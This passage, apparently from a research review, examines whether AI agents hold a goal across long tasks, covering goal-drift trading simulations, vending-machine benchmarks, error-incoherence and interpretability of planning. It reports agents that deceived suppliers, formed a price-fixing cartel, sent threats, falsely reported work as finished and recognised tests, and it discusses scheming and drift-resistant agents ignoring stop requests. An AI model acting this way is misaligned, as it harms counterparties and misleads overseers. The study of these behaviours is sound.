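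In the world-model proofs, the goal stays the same from the first action to the last. A proof that an agent's goals last would need an assumption about what the agent does when its instructions change halfway through a job, or when it has no instructions.

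## Experiments on whether agents keep to a goal over many steps

Experimenters can test what the proofs leave out by changing an agent's instructions halfway through a task, or pressing it to abandon them, and watching what it does next. If Soares is right, the models that finish long tasks should also be the ones that keep to a goal.

Testing whether an agent keeps to a goal requires measuring its skill separately, because an agent can pursue the right result throughout and still fail for lack of skill. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes this as a weakness of tests that look only at behaviour. For example, a billing agent that never repairs the wrong dates may have stopped trying, or it may not know how to write a date converter.

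### Whether models use the abilities they have

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated skill from effort by comparing each model with itself. They define goal-directedness as:

(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

Researchers estimated what a model could achieve with full use of its abilities by testing it on each part of a task separately, then simulating its result on the whole task if it performed as well on every part. For example, suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's measuring skill should allow 17 cm, and it builds 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is 0.5 because its result is halfway between the other two. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the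 skill it has.

The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement had a typical error of 10% of the height. The models had this information and could measure each block any number of times. Given one block of 8 cm and one of 8.5 cm, a model that measures each once will pick the wrong one about a third of the time. With 16 measurements of each, it will be wrong about 4% of the time.

Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first stage of a larger job than when it was the whole job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building without taking them. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini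 2.0 Flash came closest. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified tower but no better than the other models when they also had to work out which tower to build. Ranked by how fully they used their abilities, the models came in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and they mostly kept that order when the experimenters knocked down a half-built tower and let the agent choose whether to rebuild it. A model's willingness to use its abilities therefore looks like a fairly stable trait that its skill doesn't predict well.

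Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025, and the tasks used at most 15 blocks. They left out models that reason at length before acting, because they often invented the environment's replies. They also dropped runs that didn't finish in a reasonable number of steps, which may have removed some of the worst runs. A low score doesn't show that a model wants nothing. Developers often train models to be brief and finish promptly, so a model that measures once may be putting that aim ahead of building a better tower.

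### Goal drift in a simulated investment fund

Goal drift occurs when an agent's behaviour moves away from its assigned goal over a long run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by having language models manage the portfolio of an imaginary firm called Apex Capital. The opening instructions told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock served one of the two goals, so every purchase showed which goal the agent was following.

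Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news of rivals doing better and emails from unhappy stakeholders. These put pressure on it to move toward the other goal, but none contained a direct instruction to change course. The drift score is the share of the budget that went to the right stocks in a run without pressure, minus the share under pressure. If an agent put 80% into the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The maximum is 1.

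Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with 20 random variations of each condition. When the instructions only stated the goal, all four models drifted, with drift scores from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in every case.

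The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from a weakly stated profit goal. Their drift scores were above 0.9, while the two smaller models scored between 0.5 and 0.6. This is the opposite of what Soares's correlation would suggest, though part of the drift may be a reasonable response to a vague instruction. The most effective emails appealed to the agent's training to be helpful, for instance by describing the needs of a pension fund, and a human manager who received them might also wonder whether the firm's priorities had changed.

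In a harder version, the agent's real goal was low emissions, but its instructions told it to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to notice that the fund had reached that size, return to low emissions and sell the dirty stocks it had bought. Agents drifted further from the low-emissions goal when the profit phase was longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), although in the hardest conditions it was a little slow to sell the dirty stocks it already held.

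The version in which an agent has to return to its original goal is the better test of steering, because the agent must do something unlike everything in its recent record. Under pressure alone, an agent can keep its goal by repeating what it did last quarter, and a context-bound heuristic is enough for that.

The record itself seemed to cause much of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with an equally long message repeating a single token, drift mostly shrank, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's past replies with a meaningless sentence, agents were more likely to keep producing nonsense when the record was longer. The models that did this most also tended to drift most, but few of these correlations were statistically significant.

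Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so well that Arike and colleagues advise against using the test to compare newer models. They also studied only goals given in the instructions. Goals instilled by training might drift less, or not at all.

### Drift that one agent picks up from another

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) reran the 2025 simulation with newer models, using ten random variations of each condition. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed essentially no drift from the profit goal over 30 steps of pressure, an improvement on the 2025 results. GPT-4o mini still drifted.

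The improvement was fragile. Menon and colleagues had GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 steps, during which it drifted, and then put a newer model in charge for ten more steps with the same instructions and the full record. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Models that reason before acting drifted less, but the reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often identified the right goal and then failed to pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to pursuing profit, and only GPT-5.1 did so when the record included a 32-step detour toward a temporary goal.

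Companies could easily create this situation by accident. If a cheap model runs a billing migration overnight and a stronger one takes over in the morning, the stronger one receives a record of the cheap one's work. If the cheap model was tidying the old database instead of migrating it, the stronger one may continue tidying.

The size of the effect depends on the setting. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation in which the agent sorts an emergency-room queue and must put insured patients first. The agent was pressured by messages and by patient deaths. Critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, so one who waited five steps had about a one-in-three chance of surviving. Most models obeyed the instruction, and most recovered after taking over from a drifting agent, though each condition had only five random variations. The drift score counts treating the sickest first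 as a failure. I would not want every model to score zero on it, since a model that does may be obeying an instruction that another model broke out of integrity.

In another experiment, the researchers rewrote the opening instructions after 15 steps, changing the goal from profit to low emissions. They did not tell the agent about the change and left the record of its profit-seeking in place, so the new instructions conflicted with its past actions. GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched, while the standard version and Qwen3-235B consistently failed to.

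The models ranked differently again when instructions conflicted directly. The opening instructions set profit as the goal, and a user message straight afterwards set low emissions as the goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the opening instructions every time, Qwen3-235B did so less often, and the Gemini models mostly followed the user. Qwen3-235B had readily picked up drift and the Gemini models had resisted ordinary pressure, so how closely a model follows its opening instructions doesn't explain whether it drifts. Some models also wrote that they might be in a test, which could have changed how they behaved.

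### Working until the count is complete

An agent can lose its goal by swapping it for another, as in the trading simulation, or by stopping too soon. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PushBench, a benchmark in which agents must find a set number of items, such as 100 files that match a description, in the code of three well-known software projects. A program checks each submission, and the agent succeeds only when it has submitted enough distinct valid items. The individual items are easy to find, so failures come mainly from repeating work or giving up.

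Cai and colleagues tested two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4, on the larger tasks. Each solved seven of the nine tasks that asked for 50 items and three of the nine that asked for 100. Instructing them to keep a checklist of accepted items, rejected items and the number remaining did not change the success rate.

Some of the fall from seven tasks to three follows from the greater length. If an agent has a 7/9 chance of getting through 50 items and is no more likely to fail in the second 50, its chance of getting through 100 is (7/9)² ≈ 0.60, or about five tasks in nine. Three is worse than five, but with only nine tasks the difference could easily be luck. The experiment shows that these agents did not reliably keep going to 100 items, but it does not show that they become much less persistent after 50.

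Cai and colleagues also varied the scaffold while keeping the tasks and checks fixed. One version prevented the agent from stopping early, and another gave it a general memory of what it had done. The most elaborate version, called a state-tracking controller, removed duplicate submissions, moved repeated searches on to new pages and kept track of items the agent had seen but not yet submitted. The table shows the share of 36 tasks, ranging from 10 to 100 items, that each model finished in one family of scaffolds.

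| Model | Standard | Cannot stop early | General memory | State tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8% | 3% | 6% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31% | 39% | 47% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17% | 22% | 72% | 78% |

Preventing an agent from stopping barely helped, because it spent its remaining steps resubmitting items it had already found. When a controller in the scaffold tracked progress, the weakest model did almost as well as the strongest. This is good evidence for Greenblatt's point that a system can reach a distant target while the model inside cares only about the next step. General memory helped only the better models, which could do more of the tracking themselves. With it, GPT-5.4 came close to the controller's results.

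In a second set of tasks, agents had to check or repair small data files, and the same models completed none of them in the standard scaffolds. In the state-tracking version, GPT-4.1 mini completed 50% but GPT-5.4 only 25%. GPT-4.1 mini was the weakest model, and I doubt that it was the most persistent. On similar coding tasks, where the plain scaffolds also finished nothing, the existing coding tool Aider finished 92%, so a score of zero can result from a bad fit between a model and its scaffold.

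Agents also stop early on harder work. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gives agents 69 programming tasks, each with 5 to 15 steps that build on code the agent wrote earlier. Nine leading models often passed individual steps but rarely finished a whole task. When they failed, they often stopped early and reported success after checking the work only against their own expectations. Such an agent may be steering well toward a result but misjudging whether it has reached it, as the billing agent would be if it declared the migration finished without comparing the totals.

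### A vending machine business

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested whether models could run a simple business for months. They gave each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory, and o3-mini with $907. One person who did the same job for five hours finished with $844. Results varied widely between runs, and the worst Claude 3.5 Sonnet run sold nothing.

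Most breakdowns began when an agent told its assistant program to fill the machine on the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email, before the goods had arrived. The assistant reported an error, and waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. Instead, one Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent declared the business closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account and wrote to the FBI about financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier legal threats with shorter and shorter deadlines, ending with one second. An o3-mini agent began describing its actions in words instead of using its tools and did nothing for about 1,300 messages.

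The scaffold repeatedly reminded these agents to continue their mission, but this rarely helped. The Claude agent replied that there was no business to operate. It apparently still had its instructions but acted on a false belief about its situation, so a firmer goal alone might not have prevented the failure. Some agents recovered. A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent gave up and spent hundreds of messages writing gloomy fiction about itself, then noticed the date on an old delivery email and went back to selling.

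Running out of memory doesn't explain the collapses. Each agent could see only its most recent 30,000 tokens, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after that window had filled. Across nine models, the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped correlated at only 0.17. GPT-4o mini did worse with a longer memory. It also sold no more when the experimenters abolished the daily fee, and often waited for the next day.

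Andon Labs has since made the test harder. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs the vending machine for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. Suppliers may cheat or go bankrupt, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports a score of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's score.

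Newer models don't always do better. Claude Opus 5.5 earned $9,235, less than Opus 5. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports, from a post by Andon Labs, that Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth. Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details of the paper that describes it. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, and it placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. An agent may therefore score low here because it is suspicious and cautious, even if it never lost its goal.

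The successful agents kept to the profit goal in ways that a business owner might not want. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Opus 4.6 had earlier organised a price-fixing cartel when several agents ran machines in the same place. The agents were instructed to make as much money as possible, and they treated honesty as an obstacle to that.

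A bank balance doesn't show which of these habits produced it. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, notes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. A model could have doubled its earnings by haggling better, without keeping to its goal any more firmly than before.

### What a correlation across models can show

Brown, Du Toit and colleagues came closest to testing Soares's correlation directly, in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*. They suspected that persistence, dexterity and adaptability come before success on long autonomous tasks, so they built small, automatically generated tests of each and compared models' results with their scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults for agents to repair. One adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, and three other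 tests had correlations above 0.8. One test that takes only about ten steps was strongly correlated with many that take hundreds.

A correlation of 0.95 means that a straight-line fit to the adaptability scores accounts for about 90% of the variation in SWE-bench scores between models (0.95² ≈ 0.90). Newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything, so two unrelated skills can rise together across models, much as height and vocabulary do across schoolchildren. The correlation therefore doesn't show that making a model more adaptable would raise its SWE-bench score.

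*PACE* (2026) supports this reading. It argues that agents' scores on tests like SWE-bench should be predictable from cheaper tests that involve no agent, because both depend on the same abilities, such as planning, writing code and recovering from errors. If ordinary questions can predict SWE-bench scores, then the fact that an adaptability test predicts them well is weak evidence that adaptability in particular produces the success.

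With eight models, an observed correlation of 0.95 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.99, and picking the best of several tests inflates the top figure. Brown and colleagues call their results preliminary. Their predictions of SWE-bench scores were correct but had large error bars.

To get past this problem, researchers would have to change a model's persistence without changing its other skills. They could train two copies of one model, reward only one for returning to unfinished work, and give both the same long tasks. Cai and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on the whole system by changing the scaffold, which raised success a great deal. Their result doesn't show what would happen if the persistence were in the model.

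### Whether success and goal-keeping rise together

Agents have become better at keeping to a goal over the past few years, as newer models have replaced older ones. GPT-4o mini drifts from its goal in tests where its successors do not. An earlier agent running a simulated vending machine wrote to the FBI about a $2 fee, while later agents have run one profitably for a simulated year.

Among models of the same generation, the link between long-task ability and wanting is much weaker. GPT-5-mini, a small and cheap model, kept to its goal after a bad handover better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, then among Anthropic's strongest. When a goal was weakly stated, the stronger models of 2024 kept to it less well than the weaker ones. Everitt and colleagues found little relation between a model's skill and its use of that skill. These results are compatible with a correlation between long-task ability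 and wanting, but they fit less well with Soares's stronger claim that the two can hardly be separated. A defender can reply that a few dozen steps of share trading barely count as a long task.

### Whether a firmly held assignment is a want

By Soares's definition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wanted low emissions, over the range of obstacles the experiment covered, because it reached the same outcome from many starting points. It returned to low emissions after detours of many lengths and despite a stream of emails urging profit. The vending agents that cheated their suppliers got past more obstacles than anyone had intended, and they didn't need a goal of their own to do it. An assigned goal can cause harm if the assignment leaves out what the agent must not do.

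These wants mostly followed the instructions. When Menon and colleagues rewrote the goal, the GPT and Gemini models switched to the new one immediately, as Christiano's retargetable system would. GPT-5.1 also ignored a user who asked for a different goal, because the opening instructions ranked higher than the user's. Whether that is desirable depends on who the user is. Menon and colleagues point out that agents which resist drift may also be harder to correct. An agent that ignores a manipulative email could, for the same reason, ignore a legitimate request to stop.

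Qwen3-235B was probably continuing whatever the record in front of it showed. It kept seeking profit after its instructions changed to low emissions, but it also adopted GPT-4o mini's drift away from profit, which a model with a lasting attachment to profit would have resisted.

After a long period of buying clean stocks for an earlier goal, several models in the trading simulation put all their new money into profitable companies, as instructed, but kept the clean stocks they already owned. If they still wanted low emissions, they would have put new money into clean stocks too.

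## Experiments on whether agents' behaviour adds up to one goal

In ordinary work, an agent's goal is rarely as clear as it was from the purchases in the simulated investment fund. A billing agent that leaves the wrong month on some invoices may have been steering toward some other result, or it may have made a mistake. Running the same job many times can help distinguish the two, because an agent steering toward another result should keep producing the same wrong result, while mistakes should vary from run to run.

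Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that the usual fear of a superintelligent AI assumes it will be "supercoherent", meaning that it will pursue one goal very consistently. Humans seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet he called them "a hot mess" of inconsistent behaviour and changing aims. To test how intelligence relates to coherence, he asked four people to list 60 AI models, living things, famous people and institutions. Five others ranked the entries by intelligence, and another six ranked them by how well each one's behaviour fitted a single set of goals. Entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. This is weak evidence, because it only records opinions, and a company with many unrelated projects may look incoherent however well it runs each of them.

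### Separating steady errors from scattered ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, with Sohl-Dickstein among them, tried to measure the same thing in AI models. They ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right answer. Variance measures how far the individual answers spread around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, with both totals taken over all the questions:

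error-incoherence = variance / error

It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if all of its error comes from inconsistency.

Suppose a question has four options, A is correct, and a model answers it ten times. We can write each answer as four numbers, 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, and take squared distances between these lists. This is the Brier score, one of the versions that Hägele and colleagues used.

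| Ten answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0% |
| B four times, C three times, D three times | 1.34 | 0.66 | 2.00 | 33% |
| A five times, B twice, C twice, D once | 0.34 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 66% |
| A nine times, B once | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 90% |

The model that always answers B and the one that spreads its answers over B, C and D are both wrong in all ten attempts, but only the second model's answers have any variance.

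The model that answers A nine times gets the highest incoherence score, though it makes only one mistake. If a model makes only one kind of mistake on a question, with probability e, its error-incoherence is 1 − e, so the score rises as the mistake gets rarer. Suppose the billing agent completes nine migrations properly but uses a password it was not given in the tenth. It would score 90%, even if it had the same reason every time it used the password. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the failures are aimless.

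### What made errors more scattered

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included two multiple-choice tests, GPQA (difficult science questions) and MMLU (general knowledge). On SWE-bench, which uses real software faults, they ran each model 30 times on 500 tasks and recorded which checks its code passed. They also asked the models about topics such as being switched off. On one of these questions, which the researchers picked because it showed unusually high variance, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answer on almost every run.

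Longer reasoning went with more scattered errors on every kind of task, partly because models reason longer about hard questions. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the runs on each question at the median length. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones, although their accuracy was about the same. On SWE-bench, runs with more actions than usual showed the same pattern.

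Yet when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, which lets them reason for longer, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This may be consistent with the result for long runs, because a larger budget changes the conditions for every run, while sorting by length only picks out the runs that went on longer than usual. Long reasoning is probably more a symptom of trouble than a cause of it. Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets help models to backtrack and correct themselves. They tried to check this by counting how often the models wrote "Wait" in their reasoning, but found no clear pattern.

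Among the Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), error-incoherence fell with model size on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Total error fell with size at every level of difficulty. The calculation assumes that the answer key is always right. Where the key is wrong, a good model will lose the mark in the same way every time, so some of the apparently steady error on easy questions may come from the key.

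Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to copy a simple program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers take this as a sign that models learn the right objective, in this case reaching the lowest point, before they learn to pursue it reliably.

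When o4-mini's answers to the same GPQA question were averaged (ensembling), the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts, and the bias didn't change. For the model in the table that answers correctly half the time, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 0.66 to about 0.07 and the error-incoherence from 66% to about 16%.

A scaffold that combines several attempts can therefore remove scattered failures, leaving mostly steady error. A company that runs each migration ten times on copies of the database and compares the results would see far fewer scattered failures than the study did. Hägele and colleagues note that this is often impractical for agents acting in the world, since nobody can reset it between attempts.

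### What scattered failures reveal about steering

Error-incoherence describes an agent's failures, so it doesn't measure how steadily the agent pursues its goal when it succeeds. An agent might finish 97 of 100 database migrations, each by a different route, working around whatever went wrong. By Soares's definition, it would want the finished database very strongly. But if its three failures were quite unlike each other, its error-incoherence would be high.

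The main published critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, makes a similar objection. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would hardly ever fail, yet it would count as almost completely incoherent. The critic doesn't see why this should reassure anyone who worries about AI pursuing goals against human interests. One of the researchers replied that this would be a better position, because any unintended goal would vary between copies of the model and over time. I don't think that follows, because a model that rarely fails can get a high incoherence score even if it fails the same way each time, like the billing agent with the password.

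The critic also accuses the paper of switching between its technical sense of "incoherence" and the everyday one, and of overemphasizing the cases where larger models were more incoherent. The critic says that coherence stayed the same or improved in most of the experiments on model size. The researcher answered that incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison. But those two were the opinion survey and the small models copying a program. Results were mixed in the third, which used real language models.

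Hägele and colleagues accepted part of the criticism and now use the narrower term "error-incoherence", although the old term still appears in the abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the conference site. In their revised summary, they call the link between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent" and say their finding about long tasks is the most robust.

There is still a good argument that scattered errors matter. If training produces a very capable system with the wrong objective, as Soares expects, that system should fail consistently, because it is good at pursuing that objective. The network that learned to go right instead of collecting the coin failed this way. One commenter on the critique therefore took high-variance failures as some evidence against Soares's view. The critic replied that a scheming system would look friendly, and perhaps inconsistent, while people were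 measuring it.

I think the tasks are a bigger problem for the argument than scheming is. A model that gets a chemistry question wrong usually isn't pursuing another goal, and a software repair graded by tests gives an agent few other outcomes to pursue. The study is good evidence that these models had no strong competing goal that was visible in these tasks, but weaker evidence about what they would do in a job that offered them money or wider access. The research also dates from the summer of 2025.

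Hägele and colleagues give two theoretical reasons to expect incoherence in more capable models. One is that very few of the possible systems that move from state to state optimise a fixed goal, so a model won't become one that does without a lot of effort. The critic replied that very few such systems produce grammatical English either, yet training reliably gets language models to do so. Developers are also putting a lot of effort into agents that finish long tasks. The researcher accepted that any interesting property takes work to instil, and said the open question was how models will fail when they fall short.

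Their other reason is that variance builds up over a long run unless something corrects it. This is true, but a steady lean builds up faster. Suppose that each step adds a random error of typical size 1, and also a lean of 0.1 in one fixed direction. These numbers are invented. After n steps the variance is n and the squared bias is 0.01n²:

| Steps | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
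| 20 | 4 | 20 | 83% |
| 200 | 400 | 200 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9% |

If neither consistent bias nor random error were corrected, even a small bias would outweigh the random error on a long enough task. The study found the opposite trend over the task lengths it covered, so either the models' bias was very small or their errors don't add up in this simple way. We can't safely extend the trend to much longer tasks without knowing which.

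The researchers also warn that bias could come to dominate if developers train models on badly chosen objectives, because better models would then pursue the wrong thing more reliably. The vending agents suggest how this could happen, since they cheated suppliers by consistently pursuing their assignment.

### Looking for a map and a plan inside a model

Seeing where an agent ends up over repeated runs doesn't establish where it was trying to go. An agent that is wrong about the goal's location might head efficiently for the wrong place, and its moves would look careless to an observer. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the study that warned against confusing lack of skill with lack of effort, gives this as another reason why behaviour alone isn't enough to judge an agent's goals. It adds that a system with other goals could behave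 well when doing so served those goals.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes an experiment in which OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B was told to reach a goal square, one move at a time, on a grid printed as text. The 300 grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open floor to dense mazes. The model ran ten times on each grid, and its moves were compared with the shortest routes. On the smallest grids 97% of its moves were optimal, compared with 79% on the largest. It made no mistakes on open floor, but only 67% of its moves were optimal in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no statistically significant difference.

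The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were toward the key. The researchers suspect the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. If so, the model was pursuing the goal, but a context-bound heuristic diverted it, which is an example of what Carlsmith calls messy goal-directedness.

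The researchers trained probes, small networks that read particular facts from the model's internal activity. One probe predicted what was in each square of the grid from the activity just before the model began to reason, and it was right for about 70% of squares. It placed the model's own position and the goal within two squares of their true locations on average, even on the largest grids, but was much worse at finding walls. The model seems to hold an imprecise map that roughly preserves the parts that matter most for the task.

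The researchers worked out the best moves on the blurred map decoded from the model and compared them with the moves the model made. About 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map, so many apparent failures to pursue the goal may be due to the model's inaccurate map. I would treat that figure with some caution, because two of the four possible moves on open floor usually shorten the route, so even a careless move would often be right on a slightly wrong map. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid somewhat better than they fitted the decoded map.

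Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the next move right 42% of the time before the model reasoned and 66% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right about 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. For sequences of five moves or more, it was more accurate before the reasoning than after. Reasoning seems to make the model's next move clearer but its longer plan harder to read.

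None of this shows that the map or the plan causes the model's moves. Altering the model's internal activity at a single layer didn't change its behaviour, and only altering every layer at once did. The goal square was also printed in the prompt, so a probe that finds it inside the model has found a copy of the instruction. The study is evidence that an agent can represent an assigned goal and plan a few steps toward it, but it doesn't test whether the agent has a goal of its own.

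### Planning and local rules in game-playing networks

Researchers can trace causes more easily in smaller networks that play a single game. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a puzzle impossible. In 2019 researchers trained a network on the game by reward alone, without building in any search or rules for planning, and argued from its behaviour that it had learned to plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines a network of this kind and explains much of how it plans.

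The network stores its plan in a set of grids laid over the board. A high number on a square in a "right" grid means that a box on that square will go right. The network first marks a few squares next to the boxes and the targets, then extends these fragments one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until they meet. If a path runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase it, so another path can take its place. When two paths compete for the same box, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

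Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the network. Wiping the stored contents of the 59 grids that hold paths reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Editing the numbers for box and player moves made the network take a different move 88% of the time. They also strengthened the connections that extend paths, which enabled a network trained only on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level.

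They conclude that the network is a "mesa-optimizer", a system that has learned in training to pursue a goal through its own internal reasoning. The evidence for planning is strong, and much more direct than any we have for a large language model. But every part of the mechanism is a simple local rule, such as "extend this path by one square" or "erase a path that hits a wall", so finding such rules inside an agent doesn't show that it can't steer towards a goal. The planning works only in Sokoban.

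Even in this network, the internal goal differs slightly from the one that training rewarded. Training gave a small penalty for every step, but the network doesn't calculate the length of its paths. It usually takes short ones because they link up first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it choose the longer of two routes. The difference is harmless here, and the researchers could find it only because they had worked out the mechanism.

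Planning and habit conflict in one leading chess program, Leela Chess Zero. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found that its network represents moves it has not yet played and uses them to choose its next one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose at each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, the middle layers favoured the winning move but the network's final output was a different one.

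The winning move usually involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of these cases the network replaced it with a quiet one. The part of the network that estimates the chance of winning nearly always rated the position after the discarded move more highly than the position after the chosen one. The network still looked ahead, since the researchers could read the later moves of the winning line inside it. Sandmann and colleagues found that the last layers put more weight on safety. When they turned down the weight on threats from the opponent, the network solved 72% of the puzzles it had got wrong this way. In a more general set of puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved.

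So the network can work out how to win and then not do it, because a habit that usually works overrides the plan. This makes it harder to infer an agent's goal from a plan found inside it. Sandmann and colleagues also cite work showing that neural networks can do arithmetic using a collection of rules of thumb and no general method. A network that performs well may therefore be doing at least three different things: planning and following the plan, planning and sometimes ignoring the plan, or not planning at all.

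Leela normally plays with a search program that tries out moves, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions and plays the move it has explored most. Given enough search, the engine recovered the winning moves that the network had discarded. The search program contains no knowledge of chess strategy, but it keeps returning to moves that lead to good positions. Part of the engine's consistency in pursuing a win therefore comes from ordinary software outside the network.

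## Experiments that split long tasks into small steps, votes and retries

Leela's search program makes up for some of the network's lapses, but Leela still relies mainly on the network. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that gives ordinary software a much larger role. MAKER finished a task of more than a million steps without a mistake, although no call to the language model covered more than one step.

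### One call for each move

The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Leading models that try to write out the whole solution usually manage five or six disks (at most 63 moves) and fail with more.

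MAKER handles each move in the same way:

1. The software sends the model the rules, the positions of the disks, the previous move and a method for solving the puzzle. Under this method, the smallest disk moves one peg clockwise on every other turn, and the turns in between have only one legal move that leaves it alone.
2. The model returns the next move and the positions that result from it.
3. The software throws away an answer that is too long or badly formatted, and asks again.
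4. It keeps making fresh calls until one answer has three more votes than any other.
5. It passes the winning positions and move to the next call, which knows nothing else about the game so far.

Meyerson and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. They chose it by testing several models on a sample of moves and estimating the cost of the whole run with each. GPT-4.1 nano was cheaper per token and o3-mini made fewer mistakes, but both would have cost more overall. They estimated that GPT-4.1 mini saved thousands of dollars over the other commercial models. With at least three votes per move, the run took over three million calls, and all 1,048,575 moves were correct.

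### Why a small lead is enough

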